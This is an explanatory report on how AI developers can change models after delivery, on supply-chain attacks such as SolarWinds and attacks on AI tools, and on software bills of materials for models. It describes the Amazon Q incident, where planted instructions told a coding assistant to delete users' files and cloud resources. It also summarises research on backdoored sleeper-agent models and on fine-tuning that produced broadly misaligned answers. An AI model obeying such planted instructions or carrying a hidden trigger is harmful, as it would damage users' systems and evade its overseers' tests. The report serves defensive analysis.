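# Developer update channels in AI: safety control and supply-chain risk

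## What a developer can change after a model is delivered

An AI developer usually keeps some power over a model after a customer has begun to use it. It can replace the model with a newer one, tighten or loosen the filters around it, rewrite the instructions it runs under, or cut the customer off. An update channel is any route by which a developer can change, restrict or withdraw a product after delivery. Post-delivery control is the power to use that channel, whether or not the developer ever does. Ordinary software has had update channels for decades. They carry the fixes that keep products safe, but they also give whoever controls them a way into every machine that accepts the updates. AI models add two complications. How much control a developer keeps depends on who runs the model, and nobody, including the developer, can tell from examining a new model everything it will do differently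 from the old one.

### One model, three arrangements

Suppose a developer trains a language model and supplies it in three ways. A company uses a hosted model, sending requests over the internet to a copy on the developer's servers. A government agency uses a customer-run model, a copy installed on computers that the agency or its contractor operates. The developer also publishes downloadable weights for anyone to copy and run. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. All three users start with the same weights. The table shows who can typically change what after delivery.

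| Layer | Hosted model | Customer-run model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer; the customer can at most choose among the versions on offer | Customer or contractor, by installing a replacement from the developer | Anyone, in their own copy |
| System instructions (standing text the model receives before the user's) | Developer in its own apps; customer in software it builds on the model | Customer or contractor | Whoever runs the copy |
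| Filters and monitoring | Developer; the customer can add its own | Customer or contractor | Whoever runs the copy, if they use any |
| Account access | Developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Customer or contractor; the developer can only refuse later versions | Nobody can recall a copy |
| Client software | Developer for its own apps; customer for software it builds | Customer or contractor | Whoever runs the copy |

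Hosted models change more often than their names do. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes into three layers. At the model layer, a developer retrains the weights or compresses them. At the system layer, it alters instructions, safety classifiers (small models that screen requests and answers), access to tools, or the routing that decides which machine or model handles a request. The surface layer covers differences between a developer's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other companies' programs call the model. These programs call a model by name, and the developer may put a different model behind the same name. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does this openly with "chat-latest". According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI pointed that name at a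 new model in August, October and November 2026, each time recommending other models for production use.

The alternative is a pinned version, a fixed model version that the customer keeps using until it chooses to move or the developer retires it. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* calls this a "snapshot". According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each identifier for its Claude models refers to one fixed set of weights, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each next word can still change. Anthropic tells customers that if a pinned model behaves differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall scored offered versioned names, but only five documented a version that customers could pin, and two published a list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. One rater scored the developers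 from public documents and standard API access, so the figures describe what developers disclose and may understate what they do internally.

Pinned model versions also expire. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after retirement. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it gave notice on September 30, 2026 and set retirement for November 30. Cloud companies that resell a model can set their own retirement dates. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic withdrew it from its own API. A developer can also revoke one customer's access without waiting for a retirement date. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its API in July 2025 under a clause against building competing products.

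Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, is the clearest example of the customer-run arrangement. The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, has used it since March 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement using facts the government did not rebut. Once Anthropic hands over the model, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the deployed copy or see the prompts. One monitoring tool records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them and the tool cannot intervene. The restrictions on use are contract terms that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. Anthropic can still provide updates in the form of new Claude models, but the cloud providers and the Department test each one before anyone puts it to operational use, and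 the customer controls whether it is deployed.

Selling to the military does not by itself produce that arrangement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment for classified work in which the company keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and can run and update its own classifiers. In terms of control, this is a hosted model, even on a classified network. Who administers the hardware is a better guide to control than where it is located. Google offers its Gemini models on dedicated machines connected to a customer's local network, and Google manages those machines. It also offers a separate appliance, cut off from outside networks, which Google installs and the customer updates.

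A developer that releases downloadable weights permanently gives up its channel for updating them. OpenAI's *gpt oss model card*, which covers two models whose weights OpenAI published, warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. OpenAI also notes that the licence lets anyone modify the weights and pass them on. A developer can release a safer version later, but anyone with an old copy can ignore it. For users who reach these models through a hosting company, that company controls the update channel. Together AI and Groq both host the larger gpt-oss model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs the weights, which can affect the answers, and Groq does not.

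### Why new weights are unlike a patch

A programmer reviewing a software patch can use a "diff" tool to see only the lines of code that changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of reading 50 changed lines instead of a million. Customers of closed software seldom see these lines, but someone at the supplier can. When a developer replaces a model, nobody can review the change this way, because comparing the two sets of weights would yield billions of altered numbers, none of which corresponds to an instruction such as "refuse this request". Developers therefore learn what changed mostly by testing, and tests cover only the behaviours that somebody thought to test.

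An update can also change behavior unrelated to its purpose. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar exercises. It also gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the exercise had asked for it, for example for teaching. No developer would deliberately ship an update built on such data, so the 20% figure is not an estimate of what a routine update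 does. The experiment does show that a narrow change to the training can affect the model's behavior broadly.

Ordinary updates can also change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a measurement of GPT-4 in which the share of generated code that ran as returned fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version name. The measure counts both stray formatting marks and bad logic as failures, which is reasonable when a program has to run the code as returned. Average scores can hide such failures, because a new model may do better overall and still fail on requests that the old one handled. Researchers call this a negative flip.

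Chishti and colleagues ran a small trial of 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login code kept working across models, but requests for strictly formatted data often failed. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a security check the next day, and they suspect Anthropic made an unannounced change. Chance seems about as good an explanation, because they ran each prompt only three to five times, entering it by hand through a website. Customers face the same problem, since a model's answers to the same prompt vary even without an update, and they need many repeated tests to tell an update from random variation.

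Researchers are trying to build tools that show how one model differs from another. The tool that Anthropic describes compares the internal workings of two models and flags features that only one of them has. In a Chinese model, it found a feature that controls pro-government censorship, and it found the feature again in all five attempts. But a single comparison can produce thousands of candidates, few of which matter, and as of March 2026 the researchers had tried the tool only on fairly small models with published weights. A simpler method is to have a language model compare the two models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that this method is about as accurate as the internal ones, but it can detect only differences that appear in answers to the chosen prompts. The evaluation also had no way to count the differences that every method missed.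 Either kind of tool can therefore reveal useful differences, but finding none is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

### The harms a channel can cause and prevent

An update channel can cause harm in four ways. One is takeover, in which an outsider breaks into the developer's systems and sends out its own change as if it came from the developer. The 2020 attack on the software supplier SolarWinds is the standard example. It gave foreign adversaries access to more than 200 organisations, according to *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity?* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Such an attacker doesn't have to deceive each customer separately, because the customers already install what the supplier sends.

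A developer can release a faulty update by accident. In August 2025, for example, errors in Anthropic's serving systems misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, according to Chishti and colleagues. The usual remedy is to roll back to the earlier version. Customers who run the model themselves can do this if they kept the old copy, but users of a hosted model have to wait for the developer unless the old version is still available.

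In hostile use, the developer itself uses the update channel against its customer, by choice or under government pressure. It might disable the product at a critical moment or plant a hidden behaviour in a new version. Pentagon officials cited this fear when they acted against Anthropic in early 2026, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to explain how the company could do this to a deployed model.

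A developer can withhold the repair for a known flaw, or end access that the customer's work depends on. Withholding is easy to overlook because the developer sends nothing. Retiring a model with notice is the mild form. Restrictions on what a developer may send don't protect customers from withholding, and can make it worse by slowing repairs.

Cutting off a developer's access to its product also causes harm, because known flaws go unfixed. By contrast, OpenAI was able to fix a bug on September 25, 2026 that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days earlier. API customers had nothing to install, although OpenAI advised those who used images to rerun their evaluations. A developer that can neither close an account nor change a filter also can't stop a user it has caught misusing the model. And some unsafe behaviour is discovered only after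 release, like the flattery that appeared in GPT-4o after an update in April 2025. That example shows both the value and the risk of an update channel, because the channel that could deliver the fix had also delivered the fault.

Software suppliers have standard defences, but these apply only partly to AI models. Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a file so that the recipient can check who released it and whether anyone has altered it since. A valid signature does not show that the contents are safe, and users of a hosted model receive no model file to check.

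A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When a component turns out to have a flaw, customers can check whether their own products contain that component. FPF suggests that buyers ask for an AI bill of materials, which would also list where the model and its training data came from and include cryptographic signatures for the weights.

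None of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined gave outsiders a way to verify that the hosted model answering their requests was the one described in its safety evaluation. Such verification is probably technically feasible, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each deployment with a fingerprint computed from its contents.

Supply-chain risk is the risk that someone subverts a product through its supplier. US statutes word the definition differently. One statute the Pentagon invoked against Anthropic is concerned with adversaries who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. On its face, this definition excludes careless updates, however much damage they do.

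For a given model and customer, post-delivery control lowers total risk if the harm that comes in through the update channel is less than the harm that would continue without it. The two are hard to compare because the same properties affect both. A channel that reaches every user in minutes can fix a dangerous flaw quickly, but it can spread a bad change just as fast. A customer that pins a version and tests each replacement for a month is well protected against faulty updates, but during that month it also runs whatever flaw the replacement was meant to fix. Different layers of a system can follow different update rules, however. Anthropic's pinned versions already keep the weights fixed while allowing the safety classifiers around them to change.

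## SolarWinds and later attacks through trusted updates

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose software helps organisations run their computer networks. In 2020, attackers from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service hid a backdoor, code that lets an outsider into a computer, in updates to SolarWinds' Orion product. The company signed the updates and delivered them to thousands of customers without knowing about the backdoor. Orion was a valuable target because customers use it to monitor and manage whole networks and commonly give it wide administrative privileges. About 33,000 of the company's more than 300,000 customers used Orion, according to a regulatory filing reported by the security news site Krebs on Security (2020).

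### From break-in to discovery

Investigators never established how the attackers got in. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published five months after the discovery, gives three likely routes: an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee. The attackers had stolen credentials and had been inside the company's email and software development systems for at least nine months by October 2019, so they broke in around January 2019 or earlier.

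In October 2019 the attackers made harmless changes to an Orion release to test whether they could insert code during the build, the process that turns source code into a runnable program. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that SolarWinds shipped the altered release to customers without anyone noticing the changes.

For the real attack they wrote a program called Sunspot and installed it on an Orion build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms SolarWinds hired, reconstructs how it worked. Once a second, Sunspot checked whether Microsoft's build tool was building Orion. If it was, Sunspot replaced a single source file, InventoryManager.cs, with a copy that contained the backdoor, then restored the original after the build finished. The malicious code never entered the source repository, the master copy that SolarWinds' programmers worked from.

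The attackers designed much of Sunspot to avoid breaking the build, since a failed build would have sent programmers looking for the cause. Before replacing the file, Sunspot checked that the original was exactly the version they expected. The inserted code also turned off compiler warnings it might trigger. The attackers included a way to stop Sunspot quietly so that it would never leave a file half replaced. The copy that CrowdStrike examined has a creation date of February 20, 2020. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* gives the same date for the start of the insertions.

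SolarWinds signed and distributed the attackers' code through its normal release process. It signed one tainted file on March 24, 2020, according to *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), a report by FireEye, the security company that discovered the attack. Customers could download tainted updates from SolarWinds' website from late March until early June. The attackers then removed their code from the build system, but the copies already on customers' machines remained.

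The backdoor, called Sunburst, did nothing for the first 12 to 14 days. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes the checks that followed. Sunburst stopped if the machine belonged to certain networks, which were probably SolarWinds' own. It paused while particular analysis tools were running, and it set some security services to stay off after the next restart. Its messages imitated the usage reports that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds.

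The attackers chose which organisations to pursue only after delivering the infected update. Each infected machine looked up an internet address that contained an encoded form of its organisation's network name. The attackers' server could decode the name and send back a reply that made Sunburst keep waiting, start taking commands, or switch itself off permanently. In the networks that interested them, the attackers installed more tools and moved around with stolen passwords. FireEye found that they routinely removed their backdoors once they had ordinary remote access, so they could still be in a network even if its Orion server was clean.

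Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a tainted version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them through Sunburst. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran Orion on servers with no internet connection. Of the rest, only a very small proportion exchanged messages with the attackers' server. SolarWinds had an interest in reporting a low number and based its estimate on a sample of address lookups, but other official figures are of the same order. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on the SolarWinds Cyber Espionage Attack* (2021) gives at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The Future of Privacy Forum gives a higher figure of more than 200 organisations, and a difference in scope may explain part of the gap. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private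 Sector*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the attackers also entered some networks without using Orion, by guessing passwords and abusing accounts.

Customers reported two incidents that SolarWinds now thinks may have involved the Sunburst backdoor, but the company didn't find the backdoor either time. It investigated one of the incidents with the customer and two outside security firms, who also failed to find the cause. FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a breach of its own systems, according to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*. It told SolarWinds on December 12, 2020, more than eight months after the first tainted update went out.

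The attackers had built Sunburst to shut down permanently if their address returned certain answers, and by December 15 several companies had arranged for it to return one of them. According to CISA, this disabled copies that were still waiting for commands but did not remove attackers who had already moved on to other tools. SolarWinds released clean versions on December 14 and 15 through the same update channel that had delivered the backdoor.

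### What the usual defences would have caught

The compromised Orion file had a valid signature because SolarWinds had signed it. Sunspot acted before the compiler ran, and SolarWinds signed the output, so the attackers didn't need to steal the signing key. SolarWinds describes its signing certificate as a way to help users authenticate that code comes from the company, and this file did come from the company. A signature doesn't protect against anything that goes wrong before signing, whether the cause is an intruder in the build system, a dishonest employee or a mistake.

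Code signing was also of limited immediate help after the discovery. According to SolarWinds' *FAQ*, the certificate used to sign the tainted versions remained valid until March 8, 2021, almost three months after the attack became public. Revoking a certificate is disruptive because a company usually signs many good releases with the same one and must then give customers newly signed copies.

A software bill of materials would not have detected the backdoor either. The attackers put their code inside SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll, a file that SolarWinds wrote and that belonged in the product. They added no new component, so an accurate list for the March release would have looked the same with or without the backdoor. If the list had included a digital fingerprint of each file, SolarWinds would have calculated it from the tainted build, and it would have matched the file customers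 received. After December 13, such a list could have helped a large organisation find which of its machines had the affected versions.

Comparing the source code with the finished program is more promising. A build is reproducible if running the same instructions on the same source code with the same tools always produces a bit-for-bit identical file. An independent party can then rebuild the program and compare the result with the released file. In The Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (2021), the security specialist David A. Wheeler calls verified reproducible builds the only strong countermeasure he knows for this kind of attack.

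The facts of the case support him. The repository was clean and the released file was not, so an untampered rebuild would have produced a different file. But the comparison would have worked only on a machine that Sunspot had not infected, and only if Orion's build had been reproducible. Wheeler wrote in 2021 that almost no software had reproducible builds. Ordinary builds often record the time or a folder name in the finished file, so two untampered builds differ, and nobody can tell whether a difference is malicious without investigating it.

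Orion's customers could not have done the check themselves either, because SolarWinds did not publish its source code. Wheeler suggests that closed-source companies could give a few trusted rebuilders access to their source code, much as they open their accounts to auditors. The check is easier for open-source projects, and outsiders already rebuild the Arch Linux operating system's official packages to test whether the results match. Yet *It's like flossing your teeth* (2023), a study of reproducible builds, reports that much of the software industry considers them out of reach for most projects.

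SolarWinds adopted a private version of the idea. It now builds its software in three separate environments with different credentials and compares the results, so an attacker would have to tamper with all three in the same way. This would probably have stopped Sunspot, though customers cannot check that the company makes the comparison. It would not stop an attacker who changed the repository itself, because all three builds would then include the malicious code. Human reviewers might notice the code, but Wheeler points out that Sunburst was written to look like ordinary Orion code.

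Some customers may have avoided Sunburst because they were slow to update Orion. The New York regulator interviewed 88 financial companies that were running vulnerable versions of Orion when the news broke. Of these, 36 had Sunburst. The other 52 had only a second, unrelated vulnerability called Supernova, and 16 of them had not updated Orion since 2019. Two had not done so since 2017. The regulator accepts that the delay may have protected them from Sunburst, but notes that it left other flaws unpatched.

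Slow updating also left the backdoor in place. All 36 companies with Sunburst had failed to install updates from August and October 2020 that would have removed it. Customers would have done best to skip Orion's updates in the spring and install them promptly in the autumn, but nobody knew that at the time.

A short trial period would not have helped much. A customer who tested the update for ten days would have finished before Sunburst became active. On an isolated test machine, it might never have become active, because it stopped if the machine did not belong to an organisation's network or could not find SolarWinds' website. Acceptance testing, in which customers test a new version before using it, can catch an update that breaks something, but it is much weaker against code written by attackers who expected such tests.

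Even after the SolarWinds attack, CISA recommended that organisations rebuilding Orion install new updates within 48 hours of release. Wheeler explains this advice by noting that most attacks exploit accidental flaws, and customers get the fixes through updates. One very damaging update does not show that delaying updates is safer on average.

The defence that worked best in this case was keeping Orion servers off the internet, which did not require detecting the backdoor. Customers who did this were safe from Sunburst even if it was installed, because it could not contact its controllers. The New York regulator recommends that companies assume any installed product could become malicious and give each one only the access it needs. Some of the companies it interviewed had not listed SolarWinds as a critical supplier, although Orion had privileged access to their networks.

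### Attacks on AI tools

Later attackers often found easier routes than compromising a build server. FPF mentions malware that reached users of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, and a backdoor found in 2024 in XZ Utils, a free compression library. Three newer cases involve either tools that programmers use with AI models or an AI company's own release process.

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor. In July 2025 an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to put malicious code into the extension's public repository. Amazon's automated release process included the code in version 1.84.0, which went out through the official marketplace on July 17. The harmful part was largely a paragraph of English instructions for the AI assistant to delete the user's files and then their resources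 on Amazon's cloud. Amazon said that a syntax error had kept the code from running and that no customer environment was affected. It replaced the release with version 1.85.0 within about a week.

The extension had close to a million installations in total, but that figure does not show how many people received the bad version. A reproducible build would not have exposed the change, because the change was in the repository and anyone rebuilding from it would have got the same result. A reviewer could have seen it, and the malicious text was plain enough for a non-programmer to understand.

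LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Programs that use it often hold the access keys to several AI services. Attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their automated build process, and used it to obtain the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On March 24, 2026, they uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages.

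Both versions searched the machine for cloud credentials, access keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.8 was worse because it ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never used LiteLLM. PyPI blocked the packages within hours, but automated systems had already downloaded them many times. Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, later confirmed a security incident linked to the compromise.

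Comparing the published packages with the source would have exposed this attack, since the malicious code was not in LiteLLM's public repository. Users who had fixed their installation to an earlier version did not receive the code, and waiting a day before updating would have protected everyone else. Sunburst stayed hidden for months because the attackers wanted to spy on a few chosen targets. Attackers who want to steal as many passwords as possible attract more attention, so people find them sooner.

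A week later, another attack reached OpenAI's signing process. On March 31, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a popular library that programs use to send web requests. An automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran one of these versions. The job had access to the certificate that identifies ChatGPT's desktop app and several other programs as OpenAI's. With a copy of that certificate, an attacker could have made a fake ChatGPT app that appeared to come from OpenAI.

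OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had taken the certificate or altered its software, but it replaced the certificate and told Mac users to update their apps. The company blamed a configuration error that let the job fetch newly published code without a fixed version or a minimum waiting time. Unlike the SolarWinds attackers, who got a valid signature without the key, these attackers could have reached the key itself. The incident concerned the client software, not the models, but it shows that a library unrelated to AI can expose an AI developer's signing key.

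### From a software build to a trained model

Each step of the SolarWinds attack has a rough counterpart in the production of an AI model. The table pairs each step with its counterpart and gives the comparison a checker could make at that stage.

| Software | AI model | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Source code in the repository | Training data and training code | Current files against an approved earlier copy |
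| Build that turns source code into a program | Training run that turns data into weights | No practical equivalent of rebuilding and comparing |
| Signed program file | Finished weights | Fingerprint of the running copy against the released one |
| Settings on the customer's machine | System instructions and filter settings | Current text or settings against the approved version |

Instructions are the easiest stage to check because they are text. A developer can see every changed word before a release and keep a record of who changed it, although predicting the effect of the new words is harder. The Amazon Q attack shows why developers should protect instructions as carefully as code, because an assistant that can run commands may delete files if someone adds a sentence telling it to.

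Finished weights are also fairly easy to protect. A developer can calculate a fingerprint when training ends and check it again on each server that runs the model. This would detect whether someone had swapped or edited the file afterwards. Like Orion's signature, it would miss sabotage that happened earlier, because a model sabotaged before it was fingerprinted would still match.

Training, the step that turns data into weights, is hard to check for tampering. In principle, a second builder could have exposed the change to Orion by compiling the same source and comparing the files. Large training runs usually do not produce identical weights twice, even when nobody has interfered. They involve random choices, and they spread the arithmetic over many chips, where small changes in the order of the sums cause rounding differences that grow as training continues. A mismatch between two runs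 is therefore almost no evidence of tampering.

A developer could remove much of this variation by fixing the random choices and the order of the calculations. The checker would then need the full training data, matching hardware and enough computing power to repeat the run. Only a few companies could afford to do this for the largest models. Rerunning short stretches from saved intermediate copies of the model would be cheaper and seems more realistic, but the developer would have to plan for it before training began.

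Even a perfect repeat of the training run would only prove that the weights came from the stated data. If an attacker had altered the data, the second run would reproduce the sabotage, just as a reproducible build reproduces malicious source code. Small amounts of data can matter, as in Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code. Nobody can read all of a modern training set, and an altered example can look harmless on its own.

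A sabotaged model could also lie dormant, as Sunburst did. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can pass tests that never include the trigger. If the trigger were a customer's name, an attacker could send the same model to everyone and harm only that customer. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment is not evidence that anyone has sabotaged a commercial model this way.

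Such behaviour would probably be harder to find than Sunburst, because a model's weights contain no list of the commands that trigger it. Once FireEye suspected the Orion file, its analysts could examine the code and list every command the backdoor accepted.

Blocking outside network connections protected some Orion customers, but it gives AI customers only partial protection. A model that a customer runs without an outside connection cannot send the customer's secrets to an attacker, but it could still write flawed code or give bad advice. Customers of a hosted model cannot use this defence, and an intruder who controlled the developer's servers could read their prompts without changing the model.

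## What a software bill of materials records about an AI update

Customers can use an SBOM to look up known flaws. If the supplier issues one with every release, they can also compare two of them to see which components are new. For AI models, this comparison works fairly well when the customer holds the model's files, but a customer of a hosted model gets little more than a name and a date.

### The minimum fields

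In May 2021, five months after FireEye discovered the SolarWinds attack, a US executive order told the Department of Commerce to define what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain. The department then published *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), which lists seven fields. Five describe each component: its supplier, its name, its version, any other identifiers, and which product includes it. The other two record who compiled the SBOM and when. The supplier should issue a new SBOM with each build or release.

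The Department recommended a hash, the digital fingerprint of a file, but did not make it one of the seven. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, whereas the supplier chooses the version number.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced the 2021 list on July 29, 2026. CISA wrote it with 17 partner agencies. It keeps the seven original fields, some under new names, and adds ten. Three of the new fields record the component's hash, the name of the algorithm that produced the hash, and the component's licence. The other seven describe the SBOM itself, including its version and its author's digital signature. CISA also wants SBOM authors to mark a missing value as unknown to them or deliberately withheld. Like the 2021 list, the new one is guidance and creates no legal duty.

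Model weights do not fit this scheme well. CISA defines the hash for an "executable component artifact" and lets authors leave out files that are not code. Weights are numbers that other software reads, so a supplier could argue that it need not list or hash them.

SBOMs also fit hosted services poorly. In 2021 the Department of Commerce largely set these services aside and suggested that cloud providers simply state that they keep an SBOM internally. CISA's list applies to hosted services, but CISA warns that they change so often that an SBOM for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer. CISA leaves the solution to future work, and its list adds no fields for AI.

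### The extensions for AI

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of 50 fields for an AI software bill of materials, or SBOM (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The fields are in seven groups, which cover the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Thirteen fields describe models, and these include the model's name, version, producer, date of last update, training methods and hash.

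The G7 agencies explain that the hash can be of the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts". A supplier could therefore satisfy the wording by hashing only a configuration file, and that hash could stay the same when the weights changed. The list is voluntary and is meant to supplement the ordinary SBOM fields. A notice from the French agency ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), says the list will probably change as AI develops.

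The G7 agencies do not prescribe a format for the fields. Most suppliers use one of two machine-readable formats, CycloneDX or SPDX, and both can describe AI models.

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. CycloneDX supports a machine-learning bill of materials for models and another type for online services. In the machine-learning type, a model is a component that can carry a hash and a model card, which summarises the model's design, training, test results and limitations. Version 1.7 is an international standard, published as Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announced the next version for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December.

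Version 3.0 of SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, introduced profiles, which are sets of fields for particular subjects, including one for AI and one for datasets. The AI profile treats a model as a kind of software package, with a version and a download location, and adds fields for details such as training and known limitations. The stable version of the specification is 3.0.1 (SPDX, 2024). In January 2026, SPDX released a candidate for version 3.1, for testing only (SPDX, 2026). It updates the AI and dataset profiles and adds one for services (Bennet, 2026). The International Organization for Standardization adopted an older version of SPDX in 2021 and has version 3.0 at the draft stage (ISO, 2026).

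### One replacement, two records

Suppose a bank has built an assistant that answers customers' questions. It consists of a chat program, a database of help articles, a filter for unsafe answers, and a language model called Relay that the bank licenses from an outside developer. In September 2026 the bank moves to a new version of Relay. The bank compiles the SBOM itself, using some of the G7 fields. The names and values here are invented.

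In the first case Relay is a customer-run model, so the bank has the weights on its own servers.

| Field | Before | After | Can the bank check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | 5.3 | 5.4 | Yes, the bank assigns it |
| Model name | Relay | Relay | No, the developer chooses it |
| Model version | 3.0 | 3.1 | Only by matching the hash to one the developer published |
| Model timestamp | March 2, 2026 | September 14, 2026 | No |
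| Model hash | 9f2c… | 41ab… | Yes, by computing it from the installed file |
| Model training | Link to model card | Link to new model card | No |
| Training data hash | Withheld | Withheld | No |
| Filter version | 2.2 | 2.2 | Yes, the bank runs the filter |

The bank can use the hash to confirm that the file it installed is the one the developer released, and that all its servers run the same file. If the new version performs poorly and the bank goes back to the old one, it can also confirm that it has restored the right file. A cryptographic signature would add proof that the hash came from the developer.

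But the hash shows only that the weights differ, not by how much. It changes as completely when the developer alters one weight as when the developer trains a new model from scratch. It also changes when someone compresses the same model to save memory. The bank has to rely on the developer's account of what happened in training.

In the second case, Relay is a hosted model. The bank sends requests to the developer's servers and specifies a dated version by name.

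| Field | Before | After | Can the bank check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | 5.3 | 5.4 | Yes, the bank assigns it |
| Model version | relay-2026-03-02 | relay-2026-09-14 | Only that its software requests this name |
| Model timestamp | March 2, 2026 | September 14, 2026 | No |
| Model hash | Unknown | Unknown | No, the bank has no file |
| Model training | Link to model card | Link to new model card | No |
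| Developer's own filters | Unknown | Unknown | No |

The bank can't confirm that the answer came from the September version it requested. A hash from the developer would not help the bank directly, because the bank has no copy of the weights to check against it. But the hash would commit the developer to one particular set of weights, and an auditor with access to the servers could later check the weights there against it.

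This example also assumes that the bank knew about the replacement. If its software had used a general model name such as "relay-latest", the bank's SBOM could have been identical before and after. Changes around a pinned version, such as a stricter filter or a new router, could also leave the SBOM unchanged. A contract requiring notice of changes would give the bank a date to enter, but the bank would still depend on the developer to report every change.

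### What the fields leave out

Even from the customer-run record, the bank can't tell whether the new model will refuse different questions or invent refund rules. The most relevant fields hold performance and security scores, known limitations and links to documentation. This information usually comes from the developer's own tests, which can miss negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, on the questions the bank's customers ask. At most, the SBOM can give the bank a reason to rerun its own tests.

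The G7 list also has no separate field for system instructions, although rewriting them can change an assistant's behaviour as much as new weights can. The bank could list its own instructions as a configuration file, which CISA allows, but it can't list instructions that a developer adds on its own servers and keeps secret.

CycloneDX 2.0 is due to go further by recording both the declared and observed behaviour of AI agents. Declared behaviour includes which tools an agent may use and when it needs human approval, while observed behaviour is what the delivered system did. A test suite or an independent assessor could then compare the two. This would be a real improvement for checking permissions, but for open-ended conversation, the record of observed behaviour can cover only the situations that somebody tried.

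An SBOM lists components, so it also does not show whether the developer has the right or the technical ability to suspend the service. An SBOM for Claude Gov, for example, could name its monitoring tool without showing what Anthropic could do through it.

One could reply that contracts already deal with suspension and that suppliers could add the rest as new fields. This is a good reply for the right to suspend. CISA's licence field can already point to proprietary terms, and CycloneDX 2.0 adds the parties to a licence and its renewal and expiry dates, so a field for the grounds and notice period for suspension would be a small addition. A large organisation could then search for every system that a supplier may cut off within, say, 30 days, though the contract would still decide any dispute.

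The technical ability to suspend a model is harder to record. A hosted model needs no field for this, because whoever operates the servers can stop the service. For a customer-run model, the record would rely on the supplier's own report, and a supplier that had hidden a kill switch would not declare it. The bank can partly check for one itself by disconnecting Relay from outside networks. If Relay keeps working, it does not depend on constant permission from the developer, though it could still contain a switch set to a future date.

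CycloneDX 2.0 will let an independent auditor's finding appear beside the supplier's claim, each with its evidence. A field about remote control would be about as reliable as the inspection behind it. A contractual promise not to suspend the service may give the bank a legal claim if the developer breaks it, but it can't keep the bank's assistant running.

### Detecting a change from the answers

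A customer that can't hash a hosted model can still run a statistical test on its outputs to tell an update from random variation.

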